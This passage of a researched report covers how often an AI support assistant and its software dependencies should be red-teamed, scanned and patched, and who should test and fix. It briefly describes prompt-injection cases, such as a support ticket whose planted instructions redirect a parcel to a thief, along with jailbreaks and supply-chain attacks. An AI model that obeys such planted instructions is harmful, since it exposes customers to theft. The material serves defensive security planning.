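Suppose the retailer applied these deadlines to the two findings from its scan. If its gateway is on the public internet, attackers could automate the attack and read everything that passes through, so the company would have 3 days to upgrade. Taking the gateway off the internet would extend the deadline to 60 days. The textserve flaw gives an attacker control of a server, but outsiders can't reach that server directly, so its deadline would also be 60 days. If CISA added that flaw to the KEV catalogue, the deadline would fall to 3 days. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, notes that the deadlines change whenever the facts do.

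Agencies have to start meeting these deadlines by 7 December 2026. The deadlines don't bind contractors unless a contract includes them, but they affect how often a company needs to scan. A company that scans once a month learns of a new advisory 15 days after publication on average, when a 3-day deadline has already passed. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, therefore told its providers that monthly scanning is no longer enough.

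Its new rules take effect on the same day, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends checking a sample of similar machines every day for the most demanding class of certification and every 14 days for the least demanding. Systems that are unlikely to change get a full check every one to six months. According to RedGem, an earlier CISA directive told agencies to look for new devices on their networks every 7 days and to check for flaws every 14 days in many cases.

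### Guidance on AI testing

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to test AI systems before deployment and regularly while they run. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, reproduced at ATO Pathways, lets each organisation decide how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Under the catalogue, more sensitive systems need more frequent and more thorough checks, and organisations should scan again when they learn of new flaws that might affect their systems.

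Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should test systems before release and again after each major update, which counts as a new version. A 2024 red-teaming guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute also recommends testing before launch and again in operation, but sets no fixed interval.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | Which test | How often | Other triggers |
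|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Adversarial testing | No interval | None given |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Full risk assessment, which can include red-teaming | Updated report every six months | A deliberate change to the model; better test methods |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Tests against the Act's requirements | Before sale, and as appropriate in development | A significant design change brings older systems under the rules |
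| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, mostly from December 2027 | Security tests and reviews | "Regular" | Attackers exploiting a flaw, which starts a 24-hour reporting deadline |
| CISA directive | US civilian agencies | None; it sets deadlines for fixes | 3 to 60 days, or the next major upgrade | A KEV listing; a change in exposure |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that US agencies use | Detection of flaws, including scans | Samples every 1 to 14 days (recommended) | New or significantly changed systems |
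| PCI DSS | Businesses that handle card data | Scans; penetration tests | Every 3 months; every 12 months | A significant change |
| DORA | EU financial firms | Scans; yearly tests; threat-led tests for some | Every week; every year; every 3 years | An authority can change the three-year interval |
| NIST | Nobody in the private sector | AI tests; scans | "Regularly"; the organisation's choice | New flaws that might affect the system |
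| UK code | Nobody | Security testing | Before release | A major update |
| Japanese guide | Nobody | Red-teaming | Before launch and again in operation | The operator decides |

These intervals are norms, not evidence that testing this often works. The scanning rules alone range from daily to quarterly, partly because they protect different systems and partly because regulators had to choose a number. To show that weekly scans prevent more break-ins than quarterly ones, researchers would have to compare similar organisations that scan at those intervals.

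### Calculating the exposure time

Without such a comparison, the retailer can estimate how long a flaw will stay open. Suppose a test runs every T days, each run has the same chance d of finding a given flaw regardless of earlier results, and a fix takes F days.

A flaw can appear at any point between two tests, so the wait until the next one averages T/2 days. If each test finds the flaw with probability d, it takes 1/d tests on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each of the remaining 1/d − 1 adds another T days. Adding the time to fix the flaw gives

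mean exposure time = T/2 + T(1/d − 1) + F = T(1/d − 1/2) + F.

The table works through three cases and shows how each changes if the retailer halves the interval or halves the time to fix.

| Test | T | d | F | Mean exposure | Half the interval | Half the fixing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team of people, every quarter | 90 | 0.5 | 14 | 149 days | 81.5 days | 142 days |
| Automated attacks, every week | 7 | 0.2 | 14 | 45.5 days | 29.8 days | 38.5 days |
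| Dependency scan, every day | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30.5 days | 30.3 days | 15.5 days |

Scanning twice a day instead of once would save about six hours, while fixing flaws in 15 days instead of 30 would save 15 days. A company that already scans daily should therefore put any extra effort into fixing. For the quarterly red team, finding flaws sooner would help more, because 135 of the 149 days pass before anybody finds the flaw. The team could test more often or test better. If it found 90% of flaws each time instead of half, the mean exposure would fall to 69 days.

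For dependency scans, the calculation starts on the day an advisory appears. It excludes any time the flaw spent undisclosed in the retailer's software. That time can be years, and scanning more often cannot shorten it.

The formula can also suggest an interval. Assume that a red-team campaign costs $10,000, that a new flaw appears every 180 days on average, and that an open flaw loses the retailer $100 a day in wrongful refunds. These numbers are invented. Frequent testing raises the first cost and lowers the last, and their sum is lowest when

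T = √(cost of a test ÷ (new flaws per day × loss per day × (1/d − 1/2))).

With d at 0.5, this gives about 110 days, so testing every quarter would be reasonable. If each open flaw cost the retailer four times as much, the best interval would halve to 55 days. F is not in the formula because fixing a flaw takes the same time however often the team tests. The calculation suits steady losses from refunds, but not a single attack that could ruin the company, such as the theft of every customer's address. To protect against that kind of attack, the retailer should limit what the assistant can access.

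### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that each test is an independent chance to find the flaw. If so, running weak tests often would be better than running strong tests rarely. Weekly tests with d at 0.2 would almost always find a given flaw within a year, while four campaigns with d at 0.5 would miss one flaw in 16.

But a program that sends the same 500 English prompts every week cannot find a jailbreak that works only in Welsh. For that flaw d is 0, and it stays open until somebody tests differently or an attacker uses it.

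Less extreme differences between flaws matter too. Suppose the weekly test finds half of all flaws with a chance of 0.35 each time and the other half with a chance of 0.05. The average is still 0.2, but the mean exposure is 90.5 days instead of 45.5 because the hard-to-find flaws stay open for so long. A retailer that puts an average d into the formula will underestimate the mean exposure unless every flaw is equally easy to find.

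This is why the retailer needs both kinds of red-teaming. The automated test finds the easy flaws within weeks, and people look for the ones it misses. A team that tries the same three attacks every quarter has the same problem as the automated test, so the retailer should change the testers or their methods from time to time.

Scanners can fail in the same way. The scanner will miss the image decoder hidden inside photofix even if it runs every day. A scanner can also stop working without anyone noticing, for example when a password expires, and its d then falls from 1 to 0. FedRAMP requires cloud providers to treat a failure in their detection process as a vulnerability, which is a good rule for any company.

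The retailer can roughly estimate d by planting known weaknesses in the safe copy. If testers find five out of ten, d is probably between 0.2 and 0.8. That range is wide but better than a guess, and the retailer can use the missed flaws to help decide what to change.

### Events that should trigger a test

Many flaws appear when a company changes something, so it can time tests to those changes instead of relying only on a calendar. FedRAMP's rules recommend automatic checks on samples of any new or significantly changed system, and the card standard has a similar requirement. Neither definition of "significant" was written with language models in mind. For an AI system, a change is significant if it lets new people write text that the model reads, or lets the model do something it couldn't do before.

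By that definition, a new tool, permission or data source needs human red-teaming before it goes live. If the retailer added a tool that changes delivery addresses, a ticket with planted instructions could get a parcel sent to a thief. If the assistant began reading product reviews, anyone with an account could write text that the model reads. These campaigns are shorter than the quarterly ones because the testers can concentrate on what changed.

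A new model version needs the whole saved suite of attacks and some new ones, since newer models can be worse in some respects, as OpenAI found when jailbreak resistance fell in GPT-6.2. ASAPP, which sells AI customer-service agents, measures the attack success rate at each model update, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*. This is the company's own description and doesn't show how well the tests work. A small edit to the system prompt needs only the saved suite, which can run automatically in the time it takes to review the edit.

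If the retailer rented its model, the provider could change it without notice. Running the suite every week would give some warning, because a sudden jump in the success rate would suggest that the model had changed.

Outside events should also trigger some tests. When somebody publishes a new kind of attack, the testers should try it within days instead of waiting for the next campaign. The EU's Code of Practice treats a new attack method as a reason to update a model's risk assessment, since better test methods can make old results misleading. The retailer should compare each new advisory with the SBOM immediately. If a supplier reports a break-in, the retailer should replace any passwords or keys the supplier could have seen, even if the scan finds nothing.

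### Software that hasn't changed

A server that hasn't changed in a year still needs to be scanned again, because the list of known flaws grew by more than 300 a day in 2026, based on the total in The Straits Times' *Patching in the AI age* (2026).

The urgency of a known flaw can also change. In August 2026, CISA gave federal agencies new deadlines for flaws that were many years old. ComplianceHub reports a 3-day deadline for a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database that lets an attacker run code over the network. A 2015 flaw in a Linux library got 14 days because it is useful only to somebody who is already on the machine. An agency that had decided years earlier to put off fixing either flaw would have had to reconsider. CISA's guidance suggests that agencies take no more than two hours after a KEV listing to work out whether it calls for the fastest response.

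Rescanning takes little work if the retailer kept the SBOM from each build. A program can compare the stored list with new advisories every night without accessing the live server. The server still needs an occasional scan, because somebody may have installed a package by hand. Accepted findings, such as the textserve flaw, need another review whenever the model or the flaw's status changes.

### Patching fast or waiting

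The deadlines push companies to install new releases quickly. But the two LiteLLM attacks hit companies that installed new releases within minutes or hours, and a company that waited a few days would have escaped both. Programmers call this waiting period a cooldown.

William Woodruff, a security engineer, made the best-known argument for cooldowns. In eight of the ten prominent supply-chain attacks he examined, the malicious release was available for less than a week. InfoQ (2026) reports that pip 26.1 added a simple option to install only files that have been on PyPI for a minimum time, such as seven days. Willison tried it with a four-day limit on one of his own packages, three days after its latest release, and pip installed the previous version. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, counted five package managers that added the feature within six months.

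Larson, in *Relative “Dependency Cooldowns” in pip v26.0 with crontab*, argues that waiting gives people time to react, since somebody often has to examine a suspicious package by hand before PyPI removes it. Woodruff looked at only ten attacks, though, and chose prominent ones. People who notice malware quickly also write about it quickly, so such lists may omit attacks that lasted for months, which a one-week cooldown would not have helped against.

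Critics of cooldowns ask who will find the malware if everybody waits. McMahon found the March malware in LiteLLM only because he had installed the package, and universal waiting would prevent some accidental discoveries like his. Most deliberate discoveries would still happen, because the security firms that caught the October release within minutes don't need ordinary companies to install a package first.

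A more serious drawback is that a cooldown also delays fixes. In the daily-scan example, waiting seven days before installing each patch would raise the mean exposure from 30.5 to 37.5 days. CISA (2026) warns that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks, because attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. GitHub has tried to avoid this problem in Dependabot, its tool for proposing upgrades. Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing an ordinary upgrade but doesn't delay security updates, according to Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026). The exemption is fairly safe because an attacker would need a convincing security advisory as well as a malicious release to exploit it.

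Since July 2026, PyPI has not let maintainers add files to a release more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). Without that rule, someone who stole a maintainer's password could add a malicious file to a version that companies had trusted for years, and a company that had pinned the version number but not the file's hash might install it. Discussion of the rule began in January 2024 but stalled because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. It resumed after the March attacks on the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found only 56 that had added files for Python 3.14 to releases more than 14 days old. An attacker can still add a file during the first two weeks, so the rule doesn't replace a cooldown or pinning by hash.

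### Outages and hurried patches

Patches can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a string of failures that hit large organisations within a week in November 2026. Microsoft's email and office services failed, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the US for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had trouble.

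The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that banks were hurrying to install patches that week. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier.

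The evidence that haste caused these outages is thin. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun rolling out in the summer, so the fix wasn't rushed, and the company hasn't said whether it concerned security. Apple blamed an internal update and JPMorgan a software bug. Only the NSA's outage has been officially linked to patching. HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say* reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that the network didn't come back up properly after patches for flaws in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. Clayton also told a House committee that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

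An untested patch can take a system down, but the retailer can reduce that risk without waiting a week. It can install the patch on the safe copy, run its ordinary tests there, and then update one live server before the rest. The old version should stay available so that staff can switch back within minutes.

### A rule for each kind of update

The disagreement largely disappears once the retailer separates security fixes from ordinary releases. Most new releases fix no known security flaw, so waiting a few days to install them does almost no harm. A fix for a flaw that outsiders can reach is worth installing at once. The table lists a proposed rule for each case.

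| Kind of update | When to install it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a flaw that attackers already use, or one that outsiders can reach and exploit automatically | Within 3 days, with no cooldown; isolate the component until then | That the project's own advisory names this version, and that the release matches its public source code |
| Fix for a flaw that outsiders can't reach and attackers aren't known to use | In the next monthly upgrade, after a 7-day cooldown | The assistant's ordinary tests |
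| Ordinary release | In the next monthly upgrade, after a 7-day cooldown | The assistant's ordinary tests |
| Package the company has never used | After 14 days | That somebody has reviewed the package and why the company needs it |
| New release of the scanner or another build tool | After a 7-day cooldown, pinned by hash | That it runs without access to publishing credentials |
| New inference library or model | By the reason for the update, as above | The saved red-team attacks as well as the ordinary tests |
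| Release that turns out to be malicious | Remove it the same day | Which machines ran it; replace every secret on them |

The 3-day limit comes from CISA's table, and the 7-day cooldown comes from the ten attacks Woodruff reviewed. The 14 days for unfamiliar packages are a matter of judgement. Some cases won't fit any single row. For instance, a fix for a reachable flaw may come in a large release with many unrelated changes, and the retailer might prefer to block the vulnerable feature for a week while it tests the upgrade.

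The first row would have applied to the SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's key check, because anybody on the internet could have sent a request to an exposed gateway. A company using this rule would have skipped the cooldown and moved to the fixed version within three days. The cooldown would still have applied to the two malicious March releases, which contained no security fix.

### One year for the support assistant

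The schedule below combines the rules for updates with the intervals worked out earlier. The last column shows what each entry rests on.

| When | What the retailer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every build | Installs the exact files in its lock file, checks their hashes and scans the finished container image | Evidence: exact pins protected users of LiteLLM's official image in March |
| Every night | Compares the stored SBOM with several advisory databases and the KEV catalogue | Evidence that new flaws appear daily; the nightly interval is judgement, close to FedRAMP's strictest recommendation |
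| Every week | Runs the saved attacks and a fresh batch of automated ones on the safe copy | Judgement |
| Every month | Installs ordinary upgrades that have passed the cooldown, then scans again and reruns the saved attacks | Evidence for the cooldown; judgement for the month |
| February, May, August, early November | Has people red-team the whole assistant | Judgement, guided by the formula and a guessed d |
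| March, June, September, December | Runs the card standard's vulnerability scans | Rule, if the assistant connects to systems that handle card data |
| April and October | Plants known flaws to see whether the scanner and the red team find them | Judgement |
| July | Has testers start with a stolen key and see how far they get | Evidence from one incident, the October attack on LiteLLM; judgement for the date |
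| September | Has a penetration test | Rule, on the same condition as the scans |
| Before a new model, tool, permission or data source goes live | Runs the saved attacks and has people attack whatever is new | Evidence that new models can be worse in some respects; rules for some AI developers; judgement for a retailer |
| Within 3 days of learning of an urgent flaw | Installs the fix or isolates the component | Rule for US agencies; judgement for a retailer |

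The retailer can move the red-team campaigns to suit its business. In this schedule, the last one falls in early November, which leaves time to fix any problems found before the Christmas sales and the refunds that follow. An unplanned campaign can replace a planned one. If the retailer gives the assistant a new tool in April and red-teams the whole system before launch, it can move the May campaign to July.

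Most of the red-teaming entries rest on judgement, so the retailer should expect to change them. It can record when each flaw entered the system, when a test found it and when the fix went live. After a year it will have its own figures for F and a rough idea of d. If the testers find only the planted flaws in four campaigns, two campaigns a year may be enough. If they find a new way to get an undeserved refund in every campaign, the retailer should test more often and reconsider whether the assistant should issue refunds at all.

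## Who tests and who fixes

The support assistant's schedule works only if the retailer has people to run the tests and people with time to fix the problems found. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Most worked for technology companies, including firms that others hire for testing, and five were university researchers. Their teams had 4 to 50 members. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience.

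### Interviews with red-teamers in China

Eleven interviewees said that red-teaming started only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. A serious finding at that stage means reworking a finished product, so managers resist it. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that he should let the defenders win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into weather-prediction software and paused the sensors connected to it. Managers first thought the team's fake disaster reports might make good publicity, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the basic design.

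The testers rarely had the standing to push back. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

In several organisations the same people attacked the system and worked out how to defend it. One interviewee planned and ran attacks, wrote the report and suggested improvements to other departments. This saves time, because whoever finds a flaw already knows roughly where to fix it. Combining the roles can also narrow the search. A researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model look for the bugs they would expect from that training, and end up testing where the defences are strongest. One manager told testers to skip any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers had fixed it. That is a bad assumption, since the attacks collected in Gray Swan's 2025 contest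 kept working on other models.

Some teams tested only what a regulator would check. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand banned terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. At a social media company, four testers divided such a list, and each discussed only their own words. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry on safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

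Eleven of 15 interviewees had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate or unsuited to their work. One exception was a tester who needed many false news stories and used ChatGPT to write multiple versions of each one. His whole team adopted the method. The paper came out in November 2025, and automated attack tools have improved a great deal since, so this distrust may have faded.

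Seventeen interviews can show that something happens and how, but not how often. Even if the 15 people were a random sample of red-teamers, a result of 11 out of 15 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The sample wasn't random, because Ren and colleagues recruited on professional and social networks and then asked interviewees to suggest others. Two interviewees did the same job in a team of the same size, so they may have been colleagues. The lists of banned words reflect Chinese regulation, and a European retailer wouldn't have one. Pressure to release on time is less specific to China. None of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed led a developer to withhold a model.

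### Keeping the finder and the fixer apart

Microsoft divides the work more sharply. Its AI red team only identifies risks, while the teams that build the products have the staff and budget to fix them, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. The testers therefore never judge their own repairs, and the people who change the code already know how it works. This suits a company with over a hundred AI products to test. A retailer with one AI assistant can apply the same principle by making sure nobody tests a feature they built or closes a finding they were responsible for fixing.

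The two groups still have to talk. Because a fix can introduce new risks, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that purple teaming, in which attackers and defenders work together continuously, may do more to make attacks harder than a single round of red-teaming. Ren and colleagues would involve testers from the first design onwards, when plans are still easy to change. If the retailer's testers had seen a sketch of the refund tool, they could have asked for the thirty-day check before anyone built it.

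CSET drew its recommendations from a workshop it held in December 2024 with people from universities, government and companies. It points out that red-teaming measures security without improving it, so a company that pays only for testing still has to fix the problems the testers find. It recommends testing whole systems and repeating the tests regularly. Companies could also release a model to a small group first and let the red team learn from what ordinary users do. To compare two versions of a model, testers could count how many characters they have to change in a prompt to get it past each version's guardrails.

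CSET also wants companies to disclose more about their tests, and suggests that a body such as NIST collect and publish good practices. Making developers legally liable for harm might push them to test more thoroughly, though CSET concedes that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify.

Sinha and colleagues list duties for both sides of a red-team exercise. The two sides have to agree on the rules and the legal protection. The company has to tell the testers what happened to their findings, and the testers have to follow up on any finding they hear nothing more about. Someone also has to decide who warns other companies. Google, for example, released models with a training-data leak that researchers had already reported to OpenAI.

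### Surveys of who tests

Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell testing. A typical one is Pentera's *AI Security Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026), for which the company paid a research firm to survey 300 senior security executives in December 2025, all at US companies with at least 3,000 staff. About half (52%) said their penetration tests covered AI systems, yet only 4% said they had added no AI-related scenarios to their tests. These figures can both be true because the survey counted a phishing email written by AI as an AI-related scenario, although sending one doesn't test any AI system.

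HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, surveyed more than 300 security leaders at companies with revenue above $250 million. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) reports that 89% of the organisations lacked comprehensive testing of their AI systems, though two-thirds of the respondents said they formally tested at least 61% of those systems. Organisations that tested nearly all their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an AI-related incident. Testing may have helped, or well-run companies may test more and have fewer incidents for other reasons.

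Other surveys give lower or higher numbers depending on what they count:

- The testing company Applause found that a third of organisations used red-teaming when developing applications, according to ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws*.
- In a survey by World Economic Forum (2026), 64% of organisations assessed the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The forum published it with the consulting firm Accenture, as TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* notes. For 24% it was a one-time assessment, and an assessment needn't involve attacking anything.
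- The security vendor Kiteworks surveyed 225 leaders in ten industries. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of education organisations had red-teamed their AI. If the industries were about equally represented, that is one or two organisations.

Executives may also overestimate what their companies do. SANS Institute (2026), which sells security training, surveyed 536 security and IT professionals and leaders. Half of the leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed. Pentera and HackerOne surveyed only leaders.

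In Pentera's survey, 56% of respondents said several teams shared responsibility for securing AI systems. The security team alone had the job at 20% of companies, the IT or infrastructure team at 16%, and an outside provider at 6%. Sharing can work if every finding has one named owner. Otherwise, the security team may assume the programmers are fixing a flaw while the programmers assume the security team has accepted the risk. Half of the respondents named a lack of expertise as one of their two biggest barriers, and only 17% named budget, so many companies may have money for testers but be unable to find them.

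Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, says that its customers fixed only 38% of the high-risk flaws it found in applications built on language models, the lowest rate for any type of application it tests (TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026)). This may be partly because many model flaws have no patch. Cobalt's customers cared enough to pay for a test, so the rate could be lower at other companies.

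DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), funded by the UK government and carried out by the research company Ipsos, covers businesses of all sizes. Of the 31% of businesses that were using, adopting or considering AI, about a quarter had any practices for managing its security risks. Only 15% of all businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, and 6% looked further down the supply chain. Among large businesses, 48% reviewed their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of the smallest. The supplier figures are only a rough guide to how many businesses scan their software dependencies, because reviewing suppliers is different from scanning packages, but they suggest that the large companies in the vendors' surveys are unusual.

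### One security team or two

Sinha and colleagues think AI red-teaming belongs with ordinary security red-teaming. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning for flaws or breaking into the software around the model. A real attacker can attack both the model and the software, as Microsoft's testers did when they extracted users' private data, so separate teams may each miss an attack that starts in one and ends in the other.

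The cyber teams also have mature tools and decades of practice in writing rules of engagement and reporting flaws. Sinha and colleagues note that these teams adapted to the internet and to cloud services, and expect them to adapt to AI. The US Defense Department funded the work, and several of the researchers work at the Software Engineering Institute, a long-established centre for software and security research. They know cyber teams' strengths well and may be inclined to see AI as one more technology for those teams to adapt to.

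Those who want a separate discipline reply that AI systems differ in kind from software. Some propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws and bug bounties with their own rules, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Majumdar and colleagues also doubt whether cybersecurity methods carry over. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a security flaw is usually easy to reproduce and rate. But whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving user is harmful depends on who reads it, and an expert in breaking into servers has no special skill in judging that.

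Sinha and colleagues accept some of this. They advise cyber teams to bring in psychologists, chemists or other experts when a test concerns harms outside security. The remaining disagreement is mostly about who should be in charge, which depends on the harms the company most wants to prevent. The retailer wants to avoid losing refund money and customer data, which are security problems, so its red-teamers should sit in the security team. One of them should learn to attack models, and someone from customer service should join each campaign because they know what angry and confused customers write. A company that sells a therapy chatbot has more reason to put clinicians in charge and borrow security testers. A model developer has enough work for specialists in both security and other harms, but should have them run some exercises together.

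### Inside testers, hired firms, bounties and contests

Outside testers notice things that insiders have grown used to, but they often have less access to the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources frequently miss flaws. A red team's findings can also depend on its members, its instructions and whether the model has access to its tools.

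| | Inside testers | Hired firm | Bug bounty | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, logs, model weights and the people who built the system | Whatever the contract allows | Usually what a customer sees | A simulated system that the organiser builds |
| Independence | Weak, because the tester's boss may want the release | Better, though the firm hopes for repeat business | Strong, because finders choose what to attack | Strong, but the organiser sets the goals |
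| Cost | Salaries all year | A fee for each campaign | A payment for each valid report, plus staff time to sort the rest | Prizes, plus building and running the site |
| Confidentiality | Easiest to protect | Depends on the firm's own security | Relies on finders waiting before they publish | Hard to protect, because many people see the attacks that work |

Companies can combine bounties, contests and red teams. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) treats bounties as a way to find problems in live products, contests as a way to see which tactics are spreading, and red teams as a structured way to test different versions of a system. Public exercises bring in people whom companies wouldn't think to hire. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) notes that many professionals support large public or third-party tests but few people have tried to organise them.

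The large companies in Pentera's survey each spent about $300,000 a year on penetration testing, far more than the retailer could justify for one assistant. With a bug bounty, a company pays only for results, and LiteLLM learned of its SQL injection flaw this way. However, someone has to read every report, including the mistaken ones. A bounty on the live assistant would also invite strangers to try for real refunds and real customers' addresses, so the retailer should open one only on its safe copy.

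The retailer could sensibly use its own testers for most campaigns and hire a firm once or twice a year. The hired testers should get the source code as well as the system prompt, but their access should end when the work is finished, given the incidents linked to one testing vendor.

### Running a scan and clearing its findings

One engineer can maintain a dependency scanner in spare hours. Once set up, it runs automatically at every build, and the engineer only has to check that it still works. Clearing the findings takes much longer because someone who knows the application must decide what to do about each one, and many need an upgrade that somebody has to test.

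Suppose the scanner reports 40 new findings a month on the support assistant. That number is an estimate, as are the times that follow.

- Checking whether each finding matters: 40 × 15 minutes = 10 hours.
- Upgrading ten packages, which clears the findings that do matter: 10 × 2 hours = 20 hours.
- Looking after the scanner: 2 hours.

The retailer spends 15 hours clearing findings for every hour running the scanner. A second person to run scans would not help, but a tool that correctly ruled out a quarter of the findings before anyone looked at them would save two and a half hours a month. If the number of findings doubled, as the number of published flaws did in 2026, checking them would take 20 hours a month, but the upgrades might take hardly any longer because one new release often fixes several flaws.

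Unlike scanning, red-teaming takes more work from testers than from programmers. Two testers might spend 80 hours on a campaign and report three findings, which might take 45 hours to fix and retest. A company that moves money from red-teaming to scanning therefore also moves work from its testers to its programmers, who may not have agreed to it.

Every package needs an owner. The simplest rule is that the team that chose a package handles the findings for it and its transitive dependencies. Otherwise nobody feels responsible for the libraries it pulls in, because no team chose them directly.

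### Protecting the testers

Red-teamers who test for harmful content have to produce it first. Someone checking whether a model will write racist propaganda may have to play a racist for hours. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from red-teamers of guilt, nightmares, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Some testers felt worse about themselves as they became better at the job. Others don't have these problems, and red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their work.

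Most of the companies that Ren and colleagues heard about offered no formal psychological support. One woman said managers moved men off testing for AI-generated pornography after the men complained that it affected their health and sex lives. Women gradually took over because managers thought them less likely to quit. Only two of the 17 interviewees were women, and this account comes mostly from one of them, so it may not be typical. It still shows why a company should record who gets such work and whether they could have refused.

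Content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies, have faced the same problem for longer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes how most major platforms eventually began offering mental health support and limiting how much of the worst material each person sees. Microsoft's AI red team similarly lets testers disengage when they need to and gives them mental health resources.

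Pendse and colleagues borrow further ideas from actors, war photographers and therapists:

- After playing a malicious user, testers take time to step out of the role and talk about how it felt.
- Testers use a separate account or chat application for red-teaming, so that the role stays apart from the rest of their work.
- Managers vary the assignments so that nobody does only the worst ones.
- The company pays experienced testers to support their colleagues.
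- Counsellors work independently of the employer and don't report to it, and contract workers can see them too.

Nobody has tested most of these measures on red-teamers. In one study of moderators, talking to colleagues and having mental health services available were each associated with less distress, but using the services was not. People who seek counselling may be the most distressed to begin with, so the last result doesn't show that counselling fails.

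Automation may not remove the problem either. Pendse and colleagues warn that if programs handle the familiar attacks, people could be left with the strangest and most disturbing ones. People also have to look at harmful images and label them before a program can learn to recognise them. The simplest protection is to leave out material that the test doesn't need. The retailer's testers can look for undeserved refunds without seeing anything worse than rudeness, and they need disturbing content only when they check how the assistant answers a threatening or suicidal customer.

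### Staffing for three organisations

The plans below cover a small firm that rents a model for a simple chatbot, the retailer, and a developer that releases four major models a year. The roles and limits are proposals based on the evidence above. No study has established a safe number of hours with disturbing content, so the limits on those hours are deliberately cautious guesses.

| | Small firm | Retailer | Model developer |
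|---|---|---|---|
| Who red-teams | A programmer runs saved attacks, and a hired tester attacks the chatbot once a year | Two members of the security team, part-time, and a hired firm | A red team of eight, with outside experts in fields such as medicine |
| Who runs the scanner | The same programmer | The engineer who looks after the servers | Engineers in the security team |
| Who owns a finding about the model's behaviour | The programmer, who limits what the chatbot can do and reports the flaw to the provider | The assistant's lead programmer | The head of the team that trains the model, or of the product if the flaw is there |
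| Who owns a finding about a package | The programmer | The engineer who looks after the servers | The team whose service uses the package |
| Who may accept a risk | The firm's owner, in writing | The head of security for minor risks, for up to 90 days; the operations director if money or customer data is at stake | An executive who isn't responsible for the release date; the red team may appeal to the board |
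| Disturbing content | None for the firm's own staff; the hired tester's contract sets a limit | At most 2 hours a day and 4 a week, and any tester may refuse | At most 2 hours a day and 8 a week, with rotation and confidential counselling, including for contractors |

Only someone who would have to answer for the damage should be able to accept a risk. The retailer's lead programmer shouldn't be able to accept a flaw in the refund tool, because fixing it would delay their own project. Every acceptance also needs an expiry date.

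The hours in the next table are estimates for one year. The retailer's figures follow its yearly schedule, in which the hired firm runs the November campaign and the September penetration test. At $125 an hour, an 80-hour campaign costs $10,000, the amount assumed in the calculation of testing intervals.

| Work | Small firm | Retailer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team campaigns by staff | 0 | 3 × 80 = 240 | 4 × 8 people × 160 = 5,120 |
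| Looking after automated attacks and reading the results | 12 × 1 = 12 | 52 × 2 = 104 | 3 people × 1,600 = 4,800 |
| Tests before new tools, data sources or model versions | 2 × 8 = 16 | 3 × 24 = 72 | 20 × 80 = 1,600 |
| Stolen-key exercises and planted flaws | 0 | 40 + 2 × 8 = 56 | 2 × 240 = 480 |
| Fixing and retesting red-team findings | 6 × 4 = 24 | 12 × 15 = 180 | 300 × 30 = 9,000 |
| Running dependency scans | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | 12 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 40 | 52 × 10 = 520 |
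| Clearing scan findings | 12 × 4 = 48 | 12 × 30 = 360 | 12 × 400 = 4,800 |
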